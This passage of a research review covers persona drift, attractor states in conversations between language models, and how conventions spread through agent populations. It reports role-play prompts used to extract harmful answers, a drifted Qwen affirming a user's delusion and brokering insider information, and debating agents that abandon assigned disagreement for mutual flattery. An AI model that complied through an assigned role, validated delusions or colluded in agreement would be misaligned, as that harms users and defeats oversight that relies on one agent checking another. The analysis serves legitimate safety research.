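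Moving a model along the axis also changes its behaviour. Qwen had been prompted to act as a debugger, and when the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end, it stopped introducing itself as a language model and introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Pushing the models towards the assistant end made them much less likely to comply with prompts that use a role to extract harmful answers.

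Next, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering an AI's awakening and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, by then far from the assistant end, told the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

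It is less clear that this drift is a lasting change. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. In another conversation, Qwen acted as a broker of insider information after a prompt led it into that role. A series of practical how-to questions brought it back into the assistant range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

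A model has not drifted very deeply if a question about spreadsheets returns it to normal, but this recovery depends on someone asking. In a population, the next message usually comes from another agent, which may have drifted in the same direction, and a strange conversation could also end up in an agent's notes. Lu and colleagues tested neither possibility. They used simulated users and a single assistant per conversation, and none of their models was a frontier model or used reasoning.

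Distance from the assistant end is also an imperfect predictor of harm. When the researchers asked Qwen a harmful question while it was playing a role, roles further from the assistant tended to produce more harmful answers, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5 across the models. But the demon role gave much more harmful answers than the angel role, even though the two are about equally far from the assistant.

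### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues use the axis to hold a model in place. They choose a minimum value τ for the projection and correct the activations *h* whenever they fall below it:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection, with *v* scaled to length 1. Although the method is called capping, it keeps the projection from falling below τ. If the projection is 7 and τ is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and brings the projection up to 5.

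The best settings applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a role to get harmful answers, capping cut the harmful answers by nearly 60%. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the figure at roughly 50% in its summary. Performance did not fall on four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers picked these settings from many candidates using the same tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well capping works. Even after a 60% cut, a model that had complied with 80% of such prompts would still comply with about 32%.

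Capping requires access to a model's activations, which a developer using a hosted model doesn't have. A more basic problem for agents with assigned roles is that capping holds a model near the default assistant, and the long dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that such agents slide towards that default. Capping would be a sensible safeguard for an agent meant to be a plain assistant, but in a population of deliberately different characters it might speed up the loss of those differences. A cap along another direction, such as one for "strict auditor", is conceivable, but Lu and colleagues did not test one.

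### Do reminders work?

Reminding a model of its character requires access only to the prompt. Leins and colleagues tested reminders on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. The models played students with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms who were telling a friend about their school day. After every four turns, all four models rated the latest stretch of conversation on a clinical questionnaire scored from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so persona drift affects 2026 models too.

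The experiment varied what a reminder contained and when the agent received it. The fixed schedule gave the agent three reminders, while the adaptive schedule gave it one whenever its score had moved far enough from its first rating.

| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
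| Two general sentences | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full character description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full character description | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about the behaviour that had changed | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for signs of drift before sending a reminder brought no clear benefit. It also didn't reduce the number of reminders, since agents on the adaptive schedule typically received four or five reminders of the general kinds. An adaptive system can act only after the character has slipped, whereas a fixed schedule may send a reminder before that happens. A different threshold might have changed this result.

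The content of the reminder mattered much more. In the most successful version, a separate model compared the agent's current ratings with its first ones and wrote a short instruction about whatever had changed, such as to show more restlessness in the present conversation. The 87% figure covers only the decline after reminders could begin to take effect. Over the whole conversation, the average score fell by 7.7 points instead of 19.9, a decline about 61% smaller.

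Even that may overstate the benefit, because the monitor based its corrections on the same questionnaire that was used to score the agents. Leins and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may partly have learned to display the listed symptoms. The study also has no human comparison. A real student with ADHD might not show the same number of symptoms in every four-turn stretch of a chat, so the ideal line may not be flat.

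Reminders also seem to wear off quickly. Each one was present for a single reply, after which the program removed it. With the full description on a fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals that contained a reminder and fell by 5.2 over those that did not. (The second figure includes the steep early drop, before any reminders, so it exaggerates the contrast.)

Many persistent agents, including those in the AI Village, already get something like the full description on a fixed schedule. Keeping that text in a file the agent can't edit would also stop memory consolidation from gradually rewriting it. But this is only a partial defence, since the characters in *Persistent Personas?* faded even though their descriptions stayed unchanged in the prompt.

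### Gradual change or early failure?

An average that falls over time can hide very different histories. Every agent might weaken a little, or a few might abandon their role completely. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can help tell these apart. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance that an agent fails at step *t* given that it has not failed before:

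*h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*)

where *T* is the step at which the agent fails. If agents wear down, the hazard should rise with time. If some are simply unsuited to the task, it should be high at the start and then fall.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) analysed 84,540 runs of a marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could eat one marshmallow, which ended the run, or wait in the hope of getting two. Agents ate the marshmallow in 17.6% of runs, and in 6.2% of all runs they did so at the first step. More than a third of the failures therefore happened before the agent had any history to drift from. For agents that got past the first step, these figures imply an average chance of about 0.7% of giving in at each later step.

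The pattern of failure depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly constant risk of failure, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start. For two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the risk peaked early and again late in the run. Only the late peak looks like deterioration over time.

The agents' explanations also varied with when they gave in. Those that gave in early mostly wrote about temptation, while those that gave in late wrote more about costs and benefits or being tired of waiting. Bogdanov and colleagues sensibly don't take this as evidence of fatigue, because the models were trained on a lot of human writing about waiting, and tiredness is a more plausible reason to give at minute 18 than at minute 1.

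The test measures character only loosely. The rules allowed agents to eat the marshmallow, so giving in broke no instruction. Agents playing a child had 8.65 times the odds of giving in at any step of those playing an adult, and a child who grabs the marshmallow is arguably staying in character. The study is most useful for its method, since a hazard curve for a population of agents would show whether failures cluster at the start or build up over time.

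Another survival analysis, *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), covers 36,951 conversation turns with nine models. Sudden changes of subject from one prompt to the next sharply raised the risk of a model becoming inconsistent. A large accumulated change of subject was associated with a lower risk, which *Time-To-Inconsistency* interprets as a sign that models adapt. Selection could explain this equally well, because only conversations with a robust model last long enough to accumulate many changes.

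### Agents that were never distinct

Twenty agents that sound alike after a month may have sounded alike on the first day, rather than converging over time. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this initial similarity persona collapse, although nothing has been lost over time. The researchers wrote 1,144 detailed profiles covering 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each person. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 real people.

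Three measures describe the shape of a simulated population. Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person close to them in their answers. Uniformity shows whether the simulated people spread out or bunch together. Complexity estimates how many independent ways they differ in from their near neighbours. A population can do well on one measure and badly on another. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, at 0.80, but its complexity was only 7.3, compared with 14.4 for real people. Its characters reached most of the human range but varied in far fewer ways. Seven of the eight models produced more clumping than the human sample. The most extreme was CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, which gave the neutral answer "3" 83.7% of the time.

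Coverage and complexity barely rose as the researchers increased the number of characters from 50 to 1,100. Extra training on role-play seemed to make coverage worse. CoSER-Llama-8B had a coverage of 0.16, compared with 0.47 for the model it was built from.

The models that followed their profiles most faithfully also exaggerated them. For example, agents assigned high extraversion ended up more than six standard deviations apart from those assigned low extraversion. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with typical differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of people. The comparison is a little unfair, because the prompts asked for opposite extremes, and people selected for extreme scores would also be far apart. Still, exaggerated characters are a poor baseline for measuring drift, because any softening towards normal behaviour will count as loss of character.

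The results also depended heavily on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the least varied answers on the personality test and the most varied on a set of moral dilemmas. A single questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a population is diverse or uniform in general. Most of the models were fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better.

The cosine measure can't show whether a population is becoming uniform, because it compares each agent only with its own past. Two agents that each move by 0.1 could end up identical or further apart. Researchers also need to measure the average distance between different agents' answers to the same question, on the first day and at intervals after that.

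## Where do conversations between two models end up?

When two models talk to each other, each reply becomes the other model's next input, so a small tendency that both share can build up. Suppose a message's enthusiasm has a score, with 0 as neutral, and each reply keeps 90% of the enthusiasm of the message before it and adds 0.1 of its own. A model answering a person who always writes neutrally would stay at 0.1. Two copies answering each other would go from 0.1 to 0.19 to 0.271 and eventually level off at 1, ten times as high. More generally, if *s* is the share carried over and *b* is the amount added,

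*x*ₙ₊₁ = *s* · *x*ₙ + *b*

and the score settles at *b*/(1 − *s*) as long as *s* is between −1 and 1.

A conversation between two models can settle into a fixed state, enter a cycle that repeats a few states in order, or wander without settling. A fixed state or a cycle is an attractor if conversations that begin differently end up in it and return to it after a disturbance. A conversation that wanders has no attractor, even if it becomes strange.

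### Paraphrases and the telephone game

The first experiments passed a single text from agent to agent, with no conversation. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) sent human-written texts through chains of 50 agents. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length for six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

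They looked for attractors by fitting a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of the chain from its score at the start. The line uses the formula above, but one step now represents a whole chain. The attractor's position is *b*/(1 − *s*) and its strength is 1 − *s*. If texts that start with a positivity score of −0.5 end at 0.3, and texts that start at 0.5 stay there, then *s* is 0.2, the attractor is at 0.5 and its strength is 0.8.

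Attraction was strongest when agents continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so the starting text mattered less when the instruction left more freedom. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Testing a single reply could be misleading. When agents were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's at the first step, but by the ninth Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

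The method finds an attractor whenever the slope is between −1 and 1, and it found one for every combination of model, task and property. An attractor's strength is therefore more informative than its existence. In the two Llama 3 models, positivity also split into two clusters, which a single straight line can't describe.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase their own output 15 times. The wording soon began to alternate between two versions. For example, GPT-4o mini's paraphrase of a sentence about the filibuster opened with "In this way" in round seven, "In this manner" in round eight and "In this way" again in round nine.

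The researchers scored this pattern by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier. A score of 1 means an exact repeat. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone can't distinguish a cycle from a fixed state. Better evidence for a cycle is that even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did odd-numbered versions.

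The likely reason is that a paraphrase has to differ from its input, but the model sees only that input, so it can return to the wording before that. When the researchers showed the model the last two versions, the cycle grew to three steps.

Switching at random between four prompts, or alternating between four models, did not break the cycle. Editing 5% of the text after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. The cycle is fairly robust, but some of its strength came from passing on the most probable of ten candidates each time, since choosing a candidate at random weakened it.

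### Spiritual bliss

The best-known end state appears in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence in the form of blank space.

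The 90% to 100% figure refers to conversations that turned to consciousness. Anthropic says only that "most" reached the mystical ending. Word counts from 200 conversations show how uniform they were. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, an average of about 96 times each, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5%. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to do it. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated safety tests that gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. In one, Claude Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network for an auditor and ended with lines about a gateless gate.

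Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the pattern to a small bias that accumulates. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, which gave it a slightly hippie-like character, and two copies then amplified that character in each other. This explanation fits the arithmetic above, but nobody has measured how much each reply adds to the bias.

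Another possibility is that the model prefers this state and steers towards it. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts, it described them as positive and joyous. That is weak evidence, because a model can describe a state as joyful without having tried to reach it. When Anthropic let the models end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any mystical content appeared. A model steering towards bliss would presumably have continued the conversation for longer.

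The early exits suggest that having to continue is part of the cause. Two models that have nothing left to discuss must still produce another message, and thanks, farewells and symbols are easy ways to do that. This would explain why the conversations become empty, but not why they become mystical.

Results from later models support that distinction. For the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those from the 4.5 generation onwards. But the newer models' conversations still often ran out of content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of conversations, and Opus 4.6 in 57%. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular discussion of why the conversation could not end.

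Training therefore seems to change where these conversations end more easily than it stops them from deteriorating. Some pairs began by inventing a small task, but that structure faded within a few turns. An agent with real work gets new material from its tools, so these conversations are a poor guide to how often working agents end up this way. They are more relevant to agents that stay connected after finishing their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no section on open-ended conversations between copies.

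### Debates between different models

Most of these experiments used copies of one model, but a mixed population contains different models. Ko and Geiping (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including zoos, the death penalty and free college tuition. System prompts assigned the two agents in each debate opposing beliefs. The agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed pairs.

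The researchers turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers. A reply about zoos naturally resembles other replies about zoos, so they subtracted the average embedding for each topic:

*x* = *e* − (average *e* for that topic)

What remains reflects how a reply differs from others on its topic. They treated the final reply of each debate as its endpoint and checked whether different models' endpoints formed separate clusters.

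Their basin separation score compares the distance to the nearest other cloud with the spread of a model's own cloud. If *a* and *b* are endpoints of models A and B, and *μ*ₐ is the centre of A's cloud, then

*W*(A) = average of ‖*a* − *μ*ₐ‖²

*S*(A) = (average of ‖*a* − *b*‖² for the nearest model B) / *W*(A)

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take scores above 1 to mean that every model has its own region. But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two clouds already includes the spread of both:

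*S*(A) = 1 + *W*(B)/*W*(A) + ‖*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ‖²/*W*(A)

Two identical clouds would score 2. Only the last term measures how far apart the centres are, and it can be calculated from the published spreads. The table also gives each model's average pull towards its partners in mixed debates. A pull of 0 means the model ended where it does in self-play, and 1 means it ended where its partner does in self-play.

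| Model | Separation score | Part due to distance between centres | Average pull towards partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 1.09 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.357 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.07 | 0.266 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.55 | 0.442 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.71 | – |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.62 | 0.665 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.32 | 0.517 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.588 |

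With 20 topics per model, sampling noise alone would give roughly 0.1 in the middle column, so the models probably end in different places on average. But the regions overlap a good deal. For example, Nemotron's centre is closer to Gemini Flash's centre than to a typical Nemotron endpoint. Gemini Flash's high score comes largely from its narrow spread.

Two checks make it unlikely that the debate roles or a lucky run produced the separate regions, which supports the idea that the regions belong to the models. In one, the researchers gave both agents a neutral role as "discussant", and the models still moved into separate regions. In the other, they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and each model ended in a similar region every time. Both checks rely on plots that reduce the 384 numbers to two, so they don't show how much the clouds overlap when all 384 are used.

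### Which model pulls harder?

In mixed debates, Ko and Geiping first measured whether the two models ended closer together than they do in self-play. They call this pair contraction:

*C* = 1 − (distance between endpoints in the mixed debate) / (distance between self-play endpoints)

If the endpoints are 10 units apart in self-play and 7 apart after a mixed debate, *C* is 30%. The average over 17 pairings was 23.6%, so pairing models usually makes them more alike but doesn't erase their differences. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68.0% of their gap, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart than in self-play (−1.3%).

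Contraction doesn't show which model moved. For that, the researchers drew a line from A's self-play endpoint *s*ₐ to B's endpoint *s*ᵦ, and measured how far along it A's mixed endpoint *m*ₐ had travelled:

*α*ₐ = (*m*ₐ − *s*ₐ) · (*s*ᵦ − *s*ₐ) / ‖*s*ᵦ − *s*ₐ‖²

This is the pull in the table. A's dominance over B is B's pull minus A's pull, so it is positive when B moves further towards A than A moves towards B.

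Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.266, and a positive dominance score against all five of its partners. Its lead was largest over Nemotron (0.538) and GPT-4o mini (0.507). Its lead over Qwen 3.5 was only 0.042, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest pull, at 0.665, and Ko and Geiping describe it as especially malleable. But it debated only GPT-4o mini, so this result is weak evidence of how it would behave with other partners.

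Pull can also be above zero when the partner has no influence. If a self-play debate happens to end unusually far from the partner's region, an ordinary rerun would probably land closer and look like attraction. The researchers estimated that normal variation between topics would account for most of the sideways movement they saw, away from the line between the two endpoints (0.752 of 0.817). Pull should be compared with a similar baseline from repeated self-play on the same topic. This problem affects contraction less, because two uninfluenced reruns should be about as far apart as the originals.

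The transcripts explain some of the movement. A language model judged each message, and Claude Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself. Its partners did this more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku questioned whether the two agents had tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to comment in the same way. Anthropic independently found that Claude Haiku 4.5 made the conversation its main subject in 50% of free conversations with a copy of itself, so the trait doesn't depend on the debate format.

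Other pairs ended up flattering each other. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini started by discussing school uniforms and finished by exchanging near-identical compliments. Across all the debates, the average agreement score rose from 0.279 in the opening turns to 0.688 in the last three, while rebuttals fell from 0.157 to 0.061. This is probably the most worrying result in the study for anyone using one agent to check another's work, because the agents were told to hold opposite views and much of the disagreement still disappeared within 20 turns.

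### Are these really attractors?

An attractor should bring different starting points together, but the debates give mixed results. Endpoints on different topics were less spread out than the starting points for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but more spread out for the other five models. The comparison is slightly biased against the attractor idea, because the debates start from short, similar opening messages and have plenty of room to diverge. Still, it is hard to describe Claude Opus as settling into one region, because its spread grew to 2.6 times its starting value over its 10-turn debates.

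Twenty turns also don't establish that a conversation has reached a lasting state. Ko and Geiping define the endpoint as the last message, so every debate has one whether or not it has settled. The conversations were still moving away from their original topics when the runs stopped. An exchange of single emoji is a better candidate for a lasting state because little remains to change, but Anthropic's runs also stopped, after 30 turns. A longer experiment could compare turn 20 with turns 40 and 80.

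The embeddings might also reflect style. A model that always writes in slogans would occupy its own region from its first reply, without having drifted there. The plots appear to show models starting together and gradually separating. Six of the eight have exactly the same spread at the first turn, which suggests that the first point is the shared opening message. If so, some separation is inevitable as soon as the models write anything. A second embedding model gave a similar pattern of contraction between pairs, but it could also be sensitive to style.

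Fixed style can't explain everything, however, because Claude Haiku's score for commenting on the conversation rose from 0.065 in the first three turns to 0.476 in the last three. The embeddings don't reliably track opinion. For example, in debates with Grok 4.1, the two sides' messages became similar in the embedding space while their stated positions stayed far apart.

The biggest gap is that nobody disturbed these conversations to see whether they would return to the same pattern. Wang and colleagues came closest when they edited the paraphrases, but they made new edits every round, so they measured resistance to constant interference rather than recovery from a single disturbance. Mixed debates have the same limitation because their influence is also constant. A better test would interrupt two copies of a model at turn 20, give them five turns of unrelated work, and then let them continue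 freely. If they returned to their earlier pattern more often than fresh copies given the same five turns, the earlier transcript would probably be the cause. If both groups ended in that pattern equally often, the cause would more likely be the model itself, and clearing the agents' memories would not prevent the pattern for long.

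## How do conventions and cheating spread through a population?

A population of agents can settle on one word, one file format or one way of getting around a test without anyone telling it to. The agents may copy one another at random until one option becomes universal. They may share a slight bias because they run on the same model, and their interactions may amplify it. Or they may imitate whatever seems to have the group's approval. All three processes can make the population uniform, so observers can't identify the cause from the outcome alone.

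How to get a different outcome depends on what caused the first one. If it arose by chance, a rerun may well produce another, but if the agents share a bias towards it, the rerun will probably end the same way. If the agents were imitating what looked acceptable, the operator may be able to change what they see. Agreement is often useful, since agents that share files need a common format.

### Agreement by chance

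Suppose each agent uses one of several names for a shared folder. At every step two agents meet at random, and the listener adopts the speaker's name for it. Let *x* be the share of agents that say "alpha". The share rises when an alpha speaker meets a listener who uses another name, and falls when the roles are reversed. Random pairing makes these two events equally likely, so the expected share after each step is still *x*, and so is the expected share at the end. But at the end either everyone says "alpha" or nobody does, which means that

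1 × P(alpha wins) + 0 × P(alpha loses) = *x*

A name's chance of taking over therefore equals the share of agents that start with it. If 6 of 24 agents start with "alpha", it takes over 25% of the time. If all 24 start with different names, each has about a 4% chance, but one of them always takes over, so the population's eventual agreement on a name is not evidence that the name is good.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, calls this process memetic drift. The term comes from genetics, where drift means a random change in how common a gene variant is, so it is narrower than drift away from a behavioural baseline. Language models don't simply overwrite one name with another, so Tanaka's model gives each agent a probability for every label. The speaker draws one label at random from its probabilities, and the listener moves a fraction *α* of the way towards it:

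new probability = (1 − *α*) × old probability + *α* × (1 for the label it heard, 0 for the others)

When two agents are each evenly split between two labels, the speaker still has to say one of them. If it happens to say "alpha" and *α* is 0.2, the listener's probability of saying "alpha" rises from 50% to 60%, which makes the listener more likely to pass that label on. If agents could send their full probabilities instead of a single word, a population that started evenly split would stay that way.

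Tanaka measures agreement by squaring the population's average probability for each label and adding up the squares. This quantity, *U*, is 1/*K* when the population is evenly split between *K* labels and 1 when everyone agrees. From an even split, its expected increase per interaction is

Δ*U* = (*α*² / *mN*²) × (1 − 1/*K*)

where *N* is the number of agents and *m* is the number of labels in each message. Doubling the population cuts the early increase to a quarter. The time to reach agreement is roughly proportional to *mN*²/*α*² interactions. A round consists of *N* interactions, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to *N*.

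Tanaka had populations of 2 to 32 agents name an arbitrary object with one of three made-up labels, such as "vokhg". Every agent in a population ran on the same model, either GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent kept the last ten labels it had heard in memory and got no reward for agreeing with the others. For both models, the early rate of agreement fell roughly as 1/*N*², where *N* is the number of agents, and the number of interactions needed for consensus grew roughly as *N*².

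Each model and population size had only five runs. Runs stopped after 30 rounds, and the average times to consensus leave out runs that had not agreed by then, which probably makes larger populations look faster than they are. Tanaka fitted *α* to the same data instead of measuring it separately. The results support the general shape of the law better than the exact exponent.

### When a small bias decides the winner

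Chance matters less in a larger population because each message moves the average less. A bias that every copy of a model shares doesn't weaken in this way. Tanaka represents it by *h*, a small tilt in what speakers say. With two labels that start level, the favoured one wins with a probability of about

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*mNh*/*α*))

Bias starts to outweigh chance at a population of around *α*/(*m*|*h*|). Suppose *α* is 0.2, messages contain one label and *h* is 0.01, so that an undecided agent says the favoured label 50.25% of the time. That label would win about 52.5% of the time among 2 agents, 73% among 20 and more than 99.9% among 200. When Tanaka had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but with 800 it was consistently "Cat", even though "Cat" was no better a name. Agreement across many runs is therefore good evidence against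 pure chance, but it isn't evidence that the winning label is better.

Testing one fresh agent doesn't always reveal such a bias. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents played a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, and the prompt never mentioned a wider population. With ten letters available, three of the four models reached a common letter by about round 15, and Llama 2 took longer.

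The researchers then cut the choice to Q and M. A fresh Llama 3.1 70B agent chose M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from even. But all 40 populations of such agents settled on M. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose its stronger letter in 5,016 of 10,000 trials, and 26 of its 40 populations settled on it. (Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the case for a hidden bias in Claude is weak.)

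Llama 3.1's bias was in how it reacted to experience. Agents usually kept a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, but they switched from Q more readily than from M. After two mismatches, agents whose latest choice was Q switched to M 84.8% of the time, while those whose latest choice was M switched to Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56.3% of the time, and each choice of M made other agents more likely to choose it. Testing a fresh copy with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

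### Larger groups can reverse a preference

A team including the same three researchers later tested how group size affects the result (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*). They used GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B with 11 pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman". Because running thousands of live agents would have cost too much, they extracted each model's probability of choosing either word for each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five rounds. They then simulated populations by looking up these probabilities in a table.

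The shortcut seems sound for this game. The preprint *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) compared the table with live answers from Phi-4 for 64 memory states and found a significant difference in four, about as many as would be expected by chance. Results from live populations also closely matched the simulations in the three cases checked.

Interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents had, reverse it, or create one where they had none. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", Phi-4 and QwQ populations tended towards "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations tended towards "his", although the individual agents had nearly identical preferences.

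Larger groups were consistently more predictable. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 59.9% with 3 agents to 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. Above some size, every run that reached consensus chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White". A safety test on ten agents could therefore be misleading about how a thousand would behave when deployed.

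Large Llama populations often kept using both words when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", because neither word stayed dominant once nearly everyone was using it.

The speed of agreement may help distinguish biased copying from chance. Tanaka's law for unbiased copying predicts that the number of rounds needed to agree grows in proportion to the number of agents, *N*, but Flint and colleagues found that the typical number grew only with the logarithm of *N* and levelled off in very large populations. A thousand agents that agree within a few dozen rounds are therefore unlikely to be copying at random. The comparison is imperfect because agents in the naming game gained points for matching and Tanaka's did not.

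The "collective misalignment" in the title is a mismatch between what the group chooses and what its members prefer individually. It doesn't mean the group has turned against human values. Every population consisted of copies of one model. Different models have different biases, so a mixed population such as the one in Emergence World might behave differently.

### How many agents can overturn a convention?

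Once a population had agreed on a letter, it usually kept it. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this by filling every agent's memory with one letter and then adding committed agents that always used the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that changed the whole population's choice.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn the stronger letter | Needed to overturn the weaker letter |
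|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold was zero for the weaker letter in Llama 3.1 populations because they abandoned it on their own. With Llama 2, it took a majority to overturn the stronger letter. Experiments with people have supported a threshold of about 25%, but the threshold for these models depends on both the model and the convention.

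The figures are rough, since each one for Llama 3 comes from three runs and each one for the other models comes from ten. The Llama 3 agents also had a memory of three rounds instead of five. For the other models, a change counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. Agents also give up an arbitrary letter more easily than a value that training has reinforced.

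### Following the majority

An agent's bias can favour one position while imitation favours the opposite one. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions, ranging from political views to cats versus dogs. They chose one agent at a time, showed it the positions of all the others and asked which position it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous answer.

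Let *m* be the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The chance that an agent picks A closely followed

P(A) = ½ × {1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their bias towards A. If *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent facing an evenly divided group picks A about 60% of the time. But a group that starts out mostly supporting B can stay there, with about 96% of its members on B, because the agents facing that majority pick A less than 4% of the time.

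A group can be stuck like this only if *β* is above 1 and the bias is small enough. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that both conditions held for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. When they started groups on the side the model was biased against, the formula correctly predicted which pairs would keep groups there and which would let them return to the favoured side.

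In one experiment, 50 Gemma agents had settled on gender self-identification over biological sex classification. Researchers then added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification, and the group switched. It did not switch back when they removed the 35 agents. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 added agents changed the group's position only temporarily.

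The agents had no memories and no retraining, so the change could persist only through the group. Resetting agents one at a time would have no effect in this case, because each would still see the same majority.

The setup probably exaggerates conformity, though, because the prompt listed other agents' positions but gave no facts or arguments. An agent that can check a claim against a database has a better reason to resist the majority.

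### Copying a teammate's cheat

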